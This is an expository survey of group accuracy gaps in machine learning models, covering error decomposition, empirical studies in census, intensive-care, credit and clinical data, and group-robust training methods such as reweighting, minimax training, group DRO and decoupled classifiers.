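Suppose a model for predicting heart attacks is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. The training data may include too few women for the model to learn their pattern. It may include enough women, but a model fitted mostly to men cannot represent their pattern. Or women's heart attacks may depend on something nobody measured, so that no model could do better with the same data. More data of the same kind would close the gap only in the first case. Researchers can remove suspected causes one at a time from groups they construct, but with natural groups they have to infer the cause from how the errors change with the data and the model.

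### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply a standard decomposition of prediction error to each group separately. Imagine training one type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. A group's average loss over all these models has three parts:

- *Noise* is the loss of the best possible prediction from the available information. Only measuring new features can reduce it.
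- *Bias* is the extra loss of the model's typical prediction, compared with the best possible one. It measures poor fit, and the remedy is a more flexible model or a weaker penalty on complexity.
- *Variance* is the extra loss that arises because each training sample gives a slightly different model. It is high when a flexible model has few examples to learn from, and the remedy is more data.

The gap between two groups is therefore

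gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The best possible prediction here may use group membership, so any extra error a group-blind model makes because it doesn't know the group counts as bias. In the two-slope example, the gap in risk is 0.912, and the variance is zero because the data are unlimited. Noise accounts for 0.4 of the gap and bias for the other 0.512.

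The differences can also cancel out, so a model can be equally accurate for both groups without fitting both well. Under zero-one loss, variance can even improve accuracy, because a model that deviates from the typical prediction is right where that prediction is wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can give both the same expected loss without new information or extra bias or variance. The best possible model has neither bias nor variance, so the gap in its expected loss equals the difference in noise. They argue that most fairness methods close this gap by adding error, which is reasonable only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. In medicine, they consider it unethical to equalise error rates by randomising some predictions.

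Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on different subsets of the data and see how much its predictions change. Noise and bias are harder to separate. A developer can plot a group's error against the size of the training set and extend the curve to estimate where it flattens out. That level is noise plus any bias that more data cannot remove. When a developer compares two models on the same groups, the noise is the same for both and cancels out, so the comparison can show which model fits more evenly even if the noise is unknown.

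### Census incomes

Chen and colleagues used 32,561 census records to train a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Women made up 33% of the records, and gender was not one of the model's inputs. The error rate was 8.5 ± 6.9 percentage points lower for women than for men, probably because only 10% of the women had high incomes, compared with 30% of the men, so a prediction of "low" was usually right for women. But the model missed a larger share of high earners among women (44.8%) than among men (38.8%).

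Scarce data explained part of this second gap, which shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The extended curves suggest that with unlimited data it would still be about four points, and that the gap in false positives (low earners classed as high earners) would stay at about eight. Noise probably contributes to the difference in overall accuracy. By comparing people with similar features but different incomes, Chen and colleagues estimated that even the best possible model would be wrong for 10% to 19% of men and 4% to 7% of women.

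The gap was widest among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. In this group the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% of women and 46.1% of men in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. Poor fit could also produce this pattern. If a job title indicates a high salary more strongly for men, a model without gender has to interpret the title the same way for everyone, as a compromise between men and women.

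### Intensive care

Chen and colleagues' medical study covered 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital, in their natural proportions. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty used the 10,000 most common words in the notes from each patient's first 48 hours to predict deaths. White patients were by far the largest group but did not have the best accuracy. Smaller groups had both the lowest loss (Hispanic patients) and the highest (patients recorded as "Other"). The table also gives error rates for two kinds of patient, which the researchers identified from the topics in the notes.

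| Ethnic group | Patients | Died in hospital | Errors, cancer patients | Errors, cardiac patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% | 5.4% |

Group size does not determine accuracy here. Death rates explain some of the pattern, since loss was lowest in the group with the fewest deaths and highest in the group with the most. They can't explain all of it, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates.

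More training data narrowed some of the gaps but did not reliably reduce errors in every group of cancer patients, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. The figures for individual conditions are rough, because few of the 832 Hispanic patients are likely to have had cancer. The study also did not compare L1 penalties of different strengths, so it can't show whether the penalty removed words that mattered mainly for predictions about small groups.

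### Book reviews

The case for collecting more data seemed clearest in a set of 13,244 book reviews, where the task was to predict a reader's rating from the words of the review. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for these and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The extended curves levelled off at almost the same value for both, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues conclude that noise contributes hardly anything to the gap.

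That conclusion is doubtful, because a floor of 0.001 would mean that a model with enough data could predict ratings on a five-point scale almost perfectly from the text. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that estimating where such curves level off is difficult.

They then fixed the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, and far below the random forest's 0.358. They take this as evidence for collecting more data on the smaller group. But the random forest already had about 1,939 reviews of women's books. The new training set differed mainly in having far fewer reviews of men's books, so the improvement may have come from reducing the majority's influence on a shared model. It may also have come from the switch to linear regression in this test.

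In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate classifier for each group raised the error rates of both groups, because neither classifier could learn from the other group's examples.

### The effect of noisy features

A gap in accuracy can appear even when outcomes are equally hard to predict in both groups. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that random measurement error can cause a gap even when the error is the same for everyone, data is unlimited and a single true rule holds for both groups.

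In their example, the outcome equals a person's true skill. Skill averages 1 in group A, which is two thirds of the population, and 4 in group B, with variances of 0.5 and 1. The model sees only a test score, which is skill plus random error with a variance of 1. Because some of the variation in scores is just error, least squares finds a line that is flatter than the true one:

prediction = 0.73 × score + 0.55

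The flatter line pulls every prediction towards the population average of 2. On average, it overestimates group A by 0.27 and underestimates group B, which has half as many people, by 0.55. The mean squared errors are 0.64 for A and 0.90 for B.

Measurement error in effect turns covariate shift into outcome shift. The two groups have the same outcome at any given level of skill, but not at any given score. A score of 2.5 is high for group A and probably includes some luck, so the expected skill is 1.5. The same score is low for group B, so the expected skill is 3.25.

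If the model also receives group membership, the line becomes 0.4 × score + 0.6, with an extra 1.8 for members of B. The average prediction is then correct in both groups, and the squared errors fall to 0.34 and 0.52. But two people with the same skill now receive predictions 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang also show that if the groups' skills later become alike, a group-blind model immediately stops favouring either group on average, while a group-aware model keeps the old adjustment until enough new data dilutes it. They suggest reducing the measurement error, for example by measuring the same feature more than once.

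To test the theory, they added artificial noise to real data on 20,798 law students, 86% of them white. As the noise increased, the gap in squared error between white and non-white students grew for a model that predicted final grades without using race, but not for one that used race. The noise did not widen the gap between men and women, whose features were similar. Because the noise was artificial, the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in data on real groups, but not how much of the original gap it caused.

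### Adding race and ethnicity to census models

A direct way to measure how much a model loses by ignoring group membership is to retrain it with membership as an input. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* reports such a test on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. The researchers trained flexible tree-based models for two tasks, each with and without a combined field for race and ethnicity. The first task was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000, and the second was to predict which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers did not apply survey weights, so the group shares in the data only approximate those of the state.

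Using group membership as an input improved health insurance predictions for nearly every group, with smaller improvements for income predictions. Without that input, the insurance model was slightly miscalibrated for nearly all groups, while the income model showed clear signs of miscalibration only for "Other", a category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

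The researchers also tested whether differences in features could explain the gaps. They reweighted the whole population so that its features matched those of one group, then compared the model's average loss on the reweighted population with its average loss on the group. If the losses are equal, the group's features account for its gap. Features explained the gaps better for income than for insurance, where people with the same recorded features seem to have had different chances of being insured depending on their group.

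The results therefore differed by outcome even for the same groups in the same state, so developers cannot test for poor fit once and apply the result to every model. Larger groups also gained, not just small ones. In the insurance data, the largest group, Hispanic people, made up 44% of the records, so no group was large enough to dominate the average as one does in the two-slope example.

The group labeled "Other" made up less than 1% of the income data and was the closest match to the small minority described in the theory. Adding the race and ethnicity field did not correct the miscalibration for this group, but training a separate model did. The researchers suggest that the group was too small to have much influence on the shared model, even when the field was included.

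### Credit scores

Credit scoring has much larger data sets, and a law restricts the use of group membership. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later defaults among American mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for racial and ethnic minorities. It was 0.787 for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes and 0.868 for everyone else.

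Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, and dropping those applicants could distort the comparison. Blattner and Nelson therefore used defaults on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines over the following two years. They could observe these defaults for most rejected applicants too.

To find the source of the gap, they trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. They then trained separate models for each group, which should remove any loss from sharing one model. They also trained a single model that gave both groups equal weight, which should remove the majority's greater influence.

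| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Boosted trees, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| Boosted trees, equal weights | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |
| Logistic regression, one model | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| Logistic regression, separate models | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.047 |
| Logistic regression, equal weights | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.048 |

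Neither change made any real difference. Separate models also failed to improve the logistic regression, a much simpler model with 35 variables, so the result is probably not due to boosted trees already capturing group membership through their 219 credit variables. To test whether overfitting in the smaller group had cancelled out the gains from a separate model, Blattner and Nelson cut the majority's training set to the size of the minority's. The majority's accuracy barely fell. They conclude that the same credit record implies much the same risk in both groups. The separate models also used similar variables in similar ways.

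The groups differed in how much their records contained. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by the length of their records, past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread over these categories explained 0.025 of the 0.054 gap in AUC, or 46%. The same analysis explained 53% of the gap between income groups.

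The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Adding records of payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often miss, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson instead favour the explanation that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable earnings, so their first default is harder to foresee. If so, some of the gap is what Chen and colleagues call noise, which better modelling won't remove. The thin records are easier to change, but they partly reflect earlier difficulty in getting credit, a form of feedback that a representative sample of applicants would reproduce.

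Blattner and Nelson's study is the strongest evidence from a real population against the idea that shared models cause most accuracy gaps, but it has limits. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and errors in that inference would blur both the gap and any benefit from separate models. They combined all minorities into one category, so groups with different patterns could offset each other. They also oversampled disadvantaged groups, so minorities made up 22.9% of the training data and had more influence on the shared model than they would at their smaller natural share.

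AUC also depends only on how a score ranks people within a group, so it would not change if a model understated every member's risk by the same amount. Blattner and Nelson did check the mean squared error, which for minority applicants was 0.124 with one boosted-tree model and 0.125 with separate ones. But understating a whole group's risk by three percentage points would add only 0.03², or 0.0009, to that figure. An increase that small is easy to miss, but the understated risk would still matter to a lender setting interest rates.

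Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found errors of this sort in an audit of 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019 without using race or gender. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform's practice of seeking higher returns on riskier loans can't explain these gaps, because its average target return was among the highest for Black borrowers and for men.

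Coots and colleagues trace the differences to a risk model that understates risk for Black borrowers and overstates it for women. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they showed this with a model they trained on the same features. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but using such a model would break fair-lending law. Their audit covers only loans the platform approved, and they too inferred race and gender from names.

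The two credit studies are compatible because a group-blind model can rank people within each group about as well as separate models do and still overestimate or underestimate a group's overall risk. In the lending audit, this error favoured Black borrowers, who paid less than their risk implied, and disadvantaged women. Poor fit makes predictions for a group less accurate, but it doesn't always make decisions less favourable to that group.

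Even when a decision rule takes group into account, some kinds of accuracy can still differ between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applied the most accurate possible cutoff rule to calibrated credit scores, separately for white and Black people. Overall accuracy was 88.2%, but 91.0% of positive classifications were correct in the white group, compared with 78.5% in the Black group. Making the classifications equally reliable for both groups reduced overall accuracy to 86.8%.

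### Race in clinical risk models

The law restricts the use of race less in medicine, where the dispute is about whether doctors should use it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes removing demographic variables from clinical models as a growing trend. A well-known example is a 2021 recommendation to stop using race to predict kidney disease.

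The statistical case for including race is that patients with the same test results may face different risks, as in the two-slope example. In response to the objection that race is a social construct, *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), an economic analysis of equity, argues that a variable is useful for prediction if it is associated with the outcome, whatever the reason for the association. It adds that few empirical studies have examined how removing race changes the disparities that worry critics of its use.

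Critics reply that an association in one data set is a poor basis for medical practice. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) notes that American administrative databases are more likely to record race wrongly for non-white patients, whose estimates the use of race is supposed to improve. Differences between racial groups also often reflect social, economic and environmental conditions. Measuring those conditions directly might make race unnecessary, and would avoid giving a patient the average risk of a group whose circumstances they don't share. Many people also find the use of race in risk assessment offensive, which may affect their trust in the result.

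Studies of lung function support both sides. Doctors assess a patient's lungs by comparing the result of a breathing test with the value an equation predicts for a healthy person. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested such equations in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and checked whether they worked elsewhere using NHANES, an American national health survey. The table shows how adding race changed the average error for Asian people, depending on which other measurement the equation used.

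| Other measurement in the equation | Change in error, UK Biobank | Change in error, NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Height | −48.3% | +1.8% |
| Sitting height | −44.5% | +9.3% |
| Waist circumference | −45.6% | +6.7% |
| Immigration status | −23.3% | +19.3% |

In Britain, leaving race out of the equation with height nearly doubled the error for Asian people. But the same adjustment for race made predictions slightly worse in the United States. A plausible reason is that "Asian" describes different populations in the two countries, with a larger proportion of people of South Asian descent in Britain. In UK Biobank, including race also helped only half as much when the equation included immigration status, so race may partly have been a proxy for where people grew up.

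Hispanic people in the American survey fared worse. UK Biobank has no Hispanic category, so the equations treated them as "Other". Adding race raised their error by 22.1% in the equation with height. With immigration status, the increase was 4.0%.

These results do not support a general rule for or against using race in clinical models. The British figures show that removing it can do harm, and the American ones show that including it can harm a group to which the original categories do not apply. A hospital considering a race adjustment needs to test it on its own patients and check whether a direct measurement, such as sitting height or place of birth, would work as well. Khani and Liang's analysis gives a further reason to keep testing, since a group-aware model can keep predicting differences between groups after those differences have faded.

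### Audits of face analysis and speech recognition

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from audits of commercial products. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) compared how accurately commercial systems classified gender from the faces of people with lighter and darker skin. Other researchers have compared the accuracy of speech recognition across groups of speakers. Such audits can show that a gap exists, but they don't isolate the effect of minimising average error. Auditors usually test a finished product without access to its training data or the penalties and stopping rules used in training. The developers may have collected too few pictures of darker-skinned women or too few recordings of a dialect, which is sampling bias. Poor lighting or background noise may also make one group's pictures or recordings less informative. To separate these causes, researchers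 would need to train the same system on a representative sample, then see whether the gap changes with more data, a larger model or a separate model for each group.

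## Training methods that take groups into account

When a gap comes from poor fit or scarce data, a developer can change the training procedure as well as the data. Singh and colleagues proved that changing the procedure is unnecessary if a flexible model can tell the groups apart, because ordinary training is then already best for every group. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each group's errors should count. Methods differ in how they set those weights and in whether they require group membership to be known. The two-slope example, with group shares of 90% and 10%, shows which model each objective would produce if data were unlimited.

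### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest change is to divide each case's loss by its group's share of the data, which gives every group the same total influence. With two groups, training then minimises

½ × R_A(f) + ½ × R_B(f)

In the two-slope example, this gives the slope of 0.6, with risks of 0.26 for the majority and 0.66 for the minority. The developer needs group labels for the training data, but the finished model doesn't use them. The method finds the best model for an imaginary population with groups of equal size, but it doesn't guarantee how well the model will do on either group separately.

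*Resampling* has the same aim but draws equally often from each group, so minority cases appear repeatedly. *Subsampling* instead discards cases from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which can waste most of the data. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 pictures in four groups, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Subsampling would keep 56 pictures from each group, or 224 in total.

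Weighting makes estimates noisier even when no data is discarded, because the estimates depend heavily on a few cases. With 900 majority and 100 minority cases, if the two groups get equal total weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as a simple average of 360 cases.

Retraining only the last layer of a neural network takes less computation. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes a method that trains the whole network as usual, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Without group labels, a developer can still balance the classes. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues suggesting that this alone can help the worst-performing group.

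### Minimax training as a repeated game

Equal weights still leave the minority with two and a half times the majority's risk. Minimax training looks for the weights that make the worst-off group's risk as low as possible:

minimise the larger of R_A(f) and R_B(f)

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treat this as a game between a learner, which fits models, and a regulator, which sets the group weights:

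1. The regulator starts with weights equal to the group shares.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted loss.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, so groups with higher losses gain weight.
4. The two repeat these moves for a fixed number of rounds. The final predictor picks one of the fitted models at random each time.

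With η = 1, the first three slopes in the two-slope example are 0.92, 0.83 and 0.70, and the slope settles at 0.35 in later rounds. Both groups then have a risk of 0.5225, and the minority has 81% of the total weight, so each of its members counts 39 times as much as a majority member.

For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that after ln(K) / (2ε²) rounds, the worst group's training loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. For ε = 0.01, that means about 3,500 rounds with two groups and 11,500 with ten, and each round requires fitting a complete model. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the exact minimum. Least squares does this, but no efficient method can do it for classification errors in general. The size and quality of the smallest group's sample limit how well the guarantee holds on new cases.

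The groups may overlap, so a developer can protect women, older people and older women at the same time. Predictions don't require group membership as an input, which matters where the law forbids using that information.

A strict minimax solution can greatly increase the majority's loss, so Diana and colleagues also offer a version that minimises average loss while keeping every group's loss below a chosen limit. In the two-slope example, a limit of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.52. The minority's risk is then 0.08 higher than under minimax training, but the majority's falls from 0.52 to 0.33. However, for two groups and ε = 0.1, this version's proven guarantee requires about 270,000 rounds, compared with 35 for the strict version.

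### Group DRO and strong regularisation

Refitting a large neural network thousands of times is impractical. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), an algorithm that has the same minimax objective but updates the model and the group weights together. At each step, it raises the weight of the current example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by that group's weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

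If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Neural networks don't meet this condition. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) extends the theory to a non-convex case, but only for a single neuron.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets. They set the group proportions in Waterbirds themselves. In CelebA, blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new cases, in percent.

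| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
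| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks fit nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group. A model with zero loss in every group minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Reweighting has the same problem, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. The paper reports no benefit on any of the three data sets at this stage, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 17 points higher with group DRO.

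A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising the exceptions. Because the network then can't fit every training example, the objective determines which groups' errors remain. The penalty had to be a thousand times the default on CelebA and ten thousand times the default on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

The columns for ordinary training are also relevant to the earlier prediction that penalties harm small groups most. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 38.7 points. On CelebA, it raised average accuracy by a point but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points. A developer who chose the penalty strength by average accuracy on CelebA would therefore have picked the one that was worse for blond men.

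The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

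They also compared tuned versions of group DRO and equal sampling by group. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, which reached 66.4%, seemingly because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. When the loss is convex, some fixed set of group weights always reproduces the minimax solution, as the 39-to-1 weights do in the two-slope example, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

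### Choosing among minimax solutions

Minimising the worst group's risk can leave the model's behaviour on other groups undetermined. Suppose the model in the two-slope example can use a separate slope for each group. The minority's risk can't fall below 0.5, so any majority slope between 0.37 and 1.63 gives the same worst-group risk. The minimax objective is no lower at the obvious choice of 1.0 than elsewhere in that range.

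In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) therefore also require the model to be *Pareto-efficient*, which means that no other achievable model lowers one group's risk without raising another's. When the set of models and the losses are convex, every efficient model minimises some weighted average of the group risks, so the method can search over the weights.

APStar, an algorithm from Martinez and colleagues, fits a model with starting weights for the groups and records the worst group's risk. It then shifts weight towards the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk found so far, and refits. If the new model's worst-group risk is lower, that model becomes the best so far. In simulations, APStar took fewer rounds than exponential weight updates like those in the repeated game. Martinez and colleagues say they analyse its convergence in an appendix,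 but Diana and colleagues say the method comes with no such analysis.

Martinez and colleagues used the same hospital's intensive care notes as Chen and colleagues to predict deaths. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the data. A model trained in the ordinary way was right for 89.5% of patients overall but only 19.0% of the worst-served group. With equal sampling, these figures were 79.4% and 66.8%, and with the minimax Pareto model they were 76.2% and 72.6%. Because death was part of the group definition, much of the improvement for the worst-served group probably came from giving more weight to deaths, which were rare, rather than from serving older or non-white patients better.

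The group with the lowest accuracy may be the majority. In census records that were 32% women, a standard logistic regression predicted income correctly for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. Minimax Pareto training raised accuracy for men slightly, to 81.0%, and lowered it for women to 91.9%.

With three or more groups, many efficient solutions may share the same worst-group risk. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) propose minimising the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on. They show that small estimation errors can upset this order. Suppose one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another has 52%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model. But if the developer allows a worst error of 51%, an even mixture of the two becomes available, with errors of 51%, 25% and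 25%. The one-point tolerance has moved 25 points of error from the second group to the third. Their final definition therefore has to allow for this instability.

### Maximising the smallest relative improvement

Minimax training compares raw losses, so a group with unpredictable outcomes can dominate the objective even if no model could do much for it. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose comparing how much of its possible benefit each group receives:

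relative improvement = (baseline risk − model's risk) / (baseline risk − group's lowest possible risk)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. The developer fits the best model for each group alone to estimate the denominator of that group's relative improvement, then looks for the shared model whose smallest relative improvement is as large as possible. This method needs group labels in training but not at prediction. If the baseline is one of the available models, no group can end up worse off than under it, because the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero and the best solution's smallest relative improvement can't be lower than that.

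Han and colleagues took the idea from bargaining theory, where it is called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The groups are like negotiators who get the baseline if they fail to agree, and each gives up the same fraction of its best possible gain.

Their main example predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone, using American census survey data from 2018. Age was about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers. A group's *regret* is its excess risk over its own best model. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. In 26% of 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

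In the two-slope example, the baseline is a prediction of zero. The majority's risk can fall from 1.1 to 0.1, but the minority's can fall only from 0.54 to 0.5. Minimising the largest regret gives a slope of 0.6, which raises the minority's risk to 0.66. Maximin relative improvement gives a slope of one third, which lowers the risk to 0.544 for the majority and 0.518 for the minority. Each group then gets 56% of its possible reduction.

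This protects the minority from harm, but at a large loss to the majority. At a slope of 0.4, the minority is as well off as under the baseline. Moving from there to one third lowers its risk by 0.022 and raises the majority's by 0.084, although the majority is nine times as large. The criterion gives a possible gain of 0.04 the same importance as a possible gain of 1.0. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error in estimating it. Han and colleagues don't claim that their criterion is best in every setting, and recommend it mainly when groups differ greatly in how predictable they are.

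### Group membership as an input and separate models

The methods so far all use one rule for everybody. Letting the model use group membership can remove much of the conflict between groups, but if membership is just added as a feature to a linear model, the groups still share the same slope.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, define the *cost of coupling* as the largest amount, over all possible populations, by which the best shared model's loss exceeds the loss of the best separate models for each group. They prove that this cost is at least ¼ for linear models and for decision trees of limited size, even if the shared model uses group membership as an input. A tree can split on group membership, but it then has to divide its limited number of leaves between the groups.

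Their alternative trains several candidate classifiers for each group that differ in how many people they classify as positive. It then picks one classifier per group, choosing the combination with the lowest joint loss, which can include a penalty for differences between groups, such as different acceptance rates. The procedure finds the best possible combination if two conditions hold. The learner must find the most accurate classifier for each number of positive classifications, and more errors in a group must never reduce the joint loss when the numbers of positive classifications stay the same.

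In the two-slope example, separate slopes serve both groups better than minimax training does, with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, but a small group's own model may overfit. Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by including other groups' data at a lower weight θ:

minimise (sum of losses in the group) + θ × (sum of losses in other groups)

Setting θ to 0 gives a separate model, and setting it to 1 gives the pooled model. If the true slopes are 1.0 and 0.9 and the minority makes up 60 of a sample of 600, both models have an expected excess risk of roughly 0.0083 for the minority. Setting θ to about 0.1, so that each majority case counts as about a tenth of a case, reduces this to 0.0046. The developer can choose θ by testing several values on held-back data.

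Dwork and colleagues tried the method on 45 public data sets, using linear regression and an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the group. It lowered the loss on many data sets and raised it on far fewer. But separate models trained without the other group's data did considerably worse on a number of data sets than a shared model that included the group as a feature. Because the groups were stand-ins for demographic groups, the results show that the technique can work but not how often real demographic groups would benefit.

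Separate models also require groups that don't overlap, and someone has to decide how finely to divide the population.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Developers often don't know which group each person belongs to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that protects every group above a certain size without this information. It minimizes the highest average loss over all populations within a set distance of the observed one. The developer only has to choose α, the smallest share of the population that a protected group can have. A distance of (1/α − 1)², using a standard measure of how much the probabilities change, is then enough to cover every such group.

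In practice, training minimises the average of

(loss − η)² for cases with a loss above η, and 0 for the rest

so it ignores people whom the model already serves well. The developer searches for the threshold η that gives the lowest overall bound. That bound is then an upper limit on every group's risk, but it can be much higher than the true risk if losses vary widely within a group.

A simpler relative of this method, CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss among the worst-served fraction α of people. In the two-slope example, with α = 0.1 and both x and the noise following bell curves, it gives a slope of about 0.81. The minority's risk is then 0.87, which is modestly better than 1.02 but still far from the 0.52 under minimax training. Slightly more than half of the worst-served tenth belong to the majority, because the majority is so much larger that it has more people with unlucky outcomes.

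Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to stop a feedback loop in which badly served users leave, their group shrinks, and the next model serves it even worse. They tested their method on an autocomplete tool trained on 366,361 tweets, setting the share in African-American English to values between 10% and 90%. Paid participants retyped tweets with the tool and rated it, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate user numbers over time. The minority group's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction willing to continue using the tool rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for users assigned Standard American English.

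They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method is also vulnerable to outliers, since an adversary's false records can look just like those of a badly served minority.

Other methods use a first model's mistakes to find the minority. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model, stops before it gets every training example right, and lists the examples it still gets wrong. It then trains a second model from the start, repeating each listed example several times. The first model usually learns the misleading clue early, so its mistakes include many cases where the clue fails, such as waterbirds on land.

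On four data sets, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered overall accuracy by 4.2. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But Liu and colleagues found group labels in a small validation set essential for deciding how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticises many methods of this type for assuming that the developer knows all the relevant groups at the validation stage. *ProME* (2026) avoids group labels in training by building its own groupings from the inputs and class labels.

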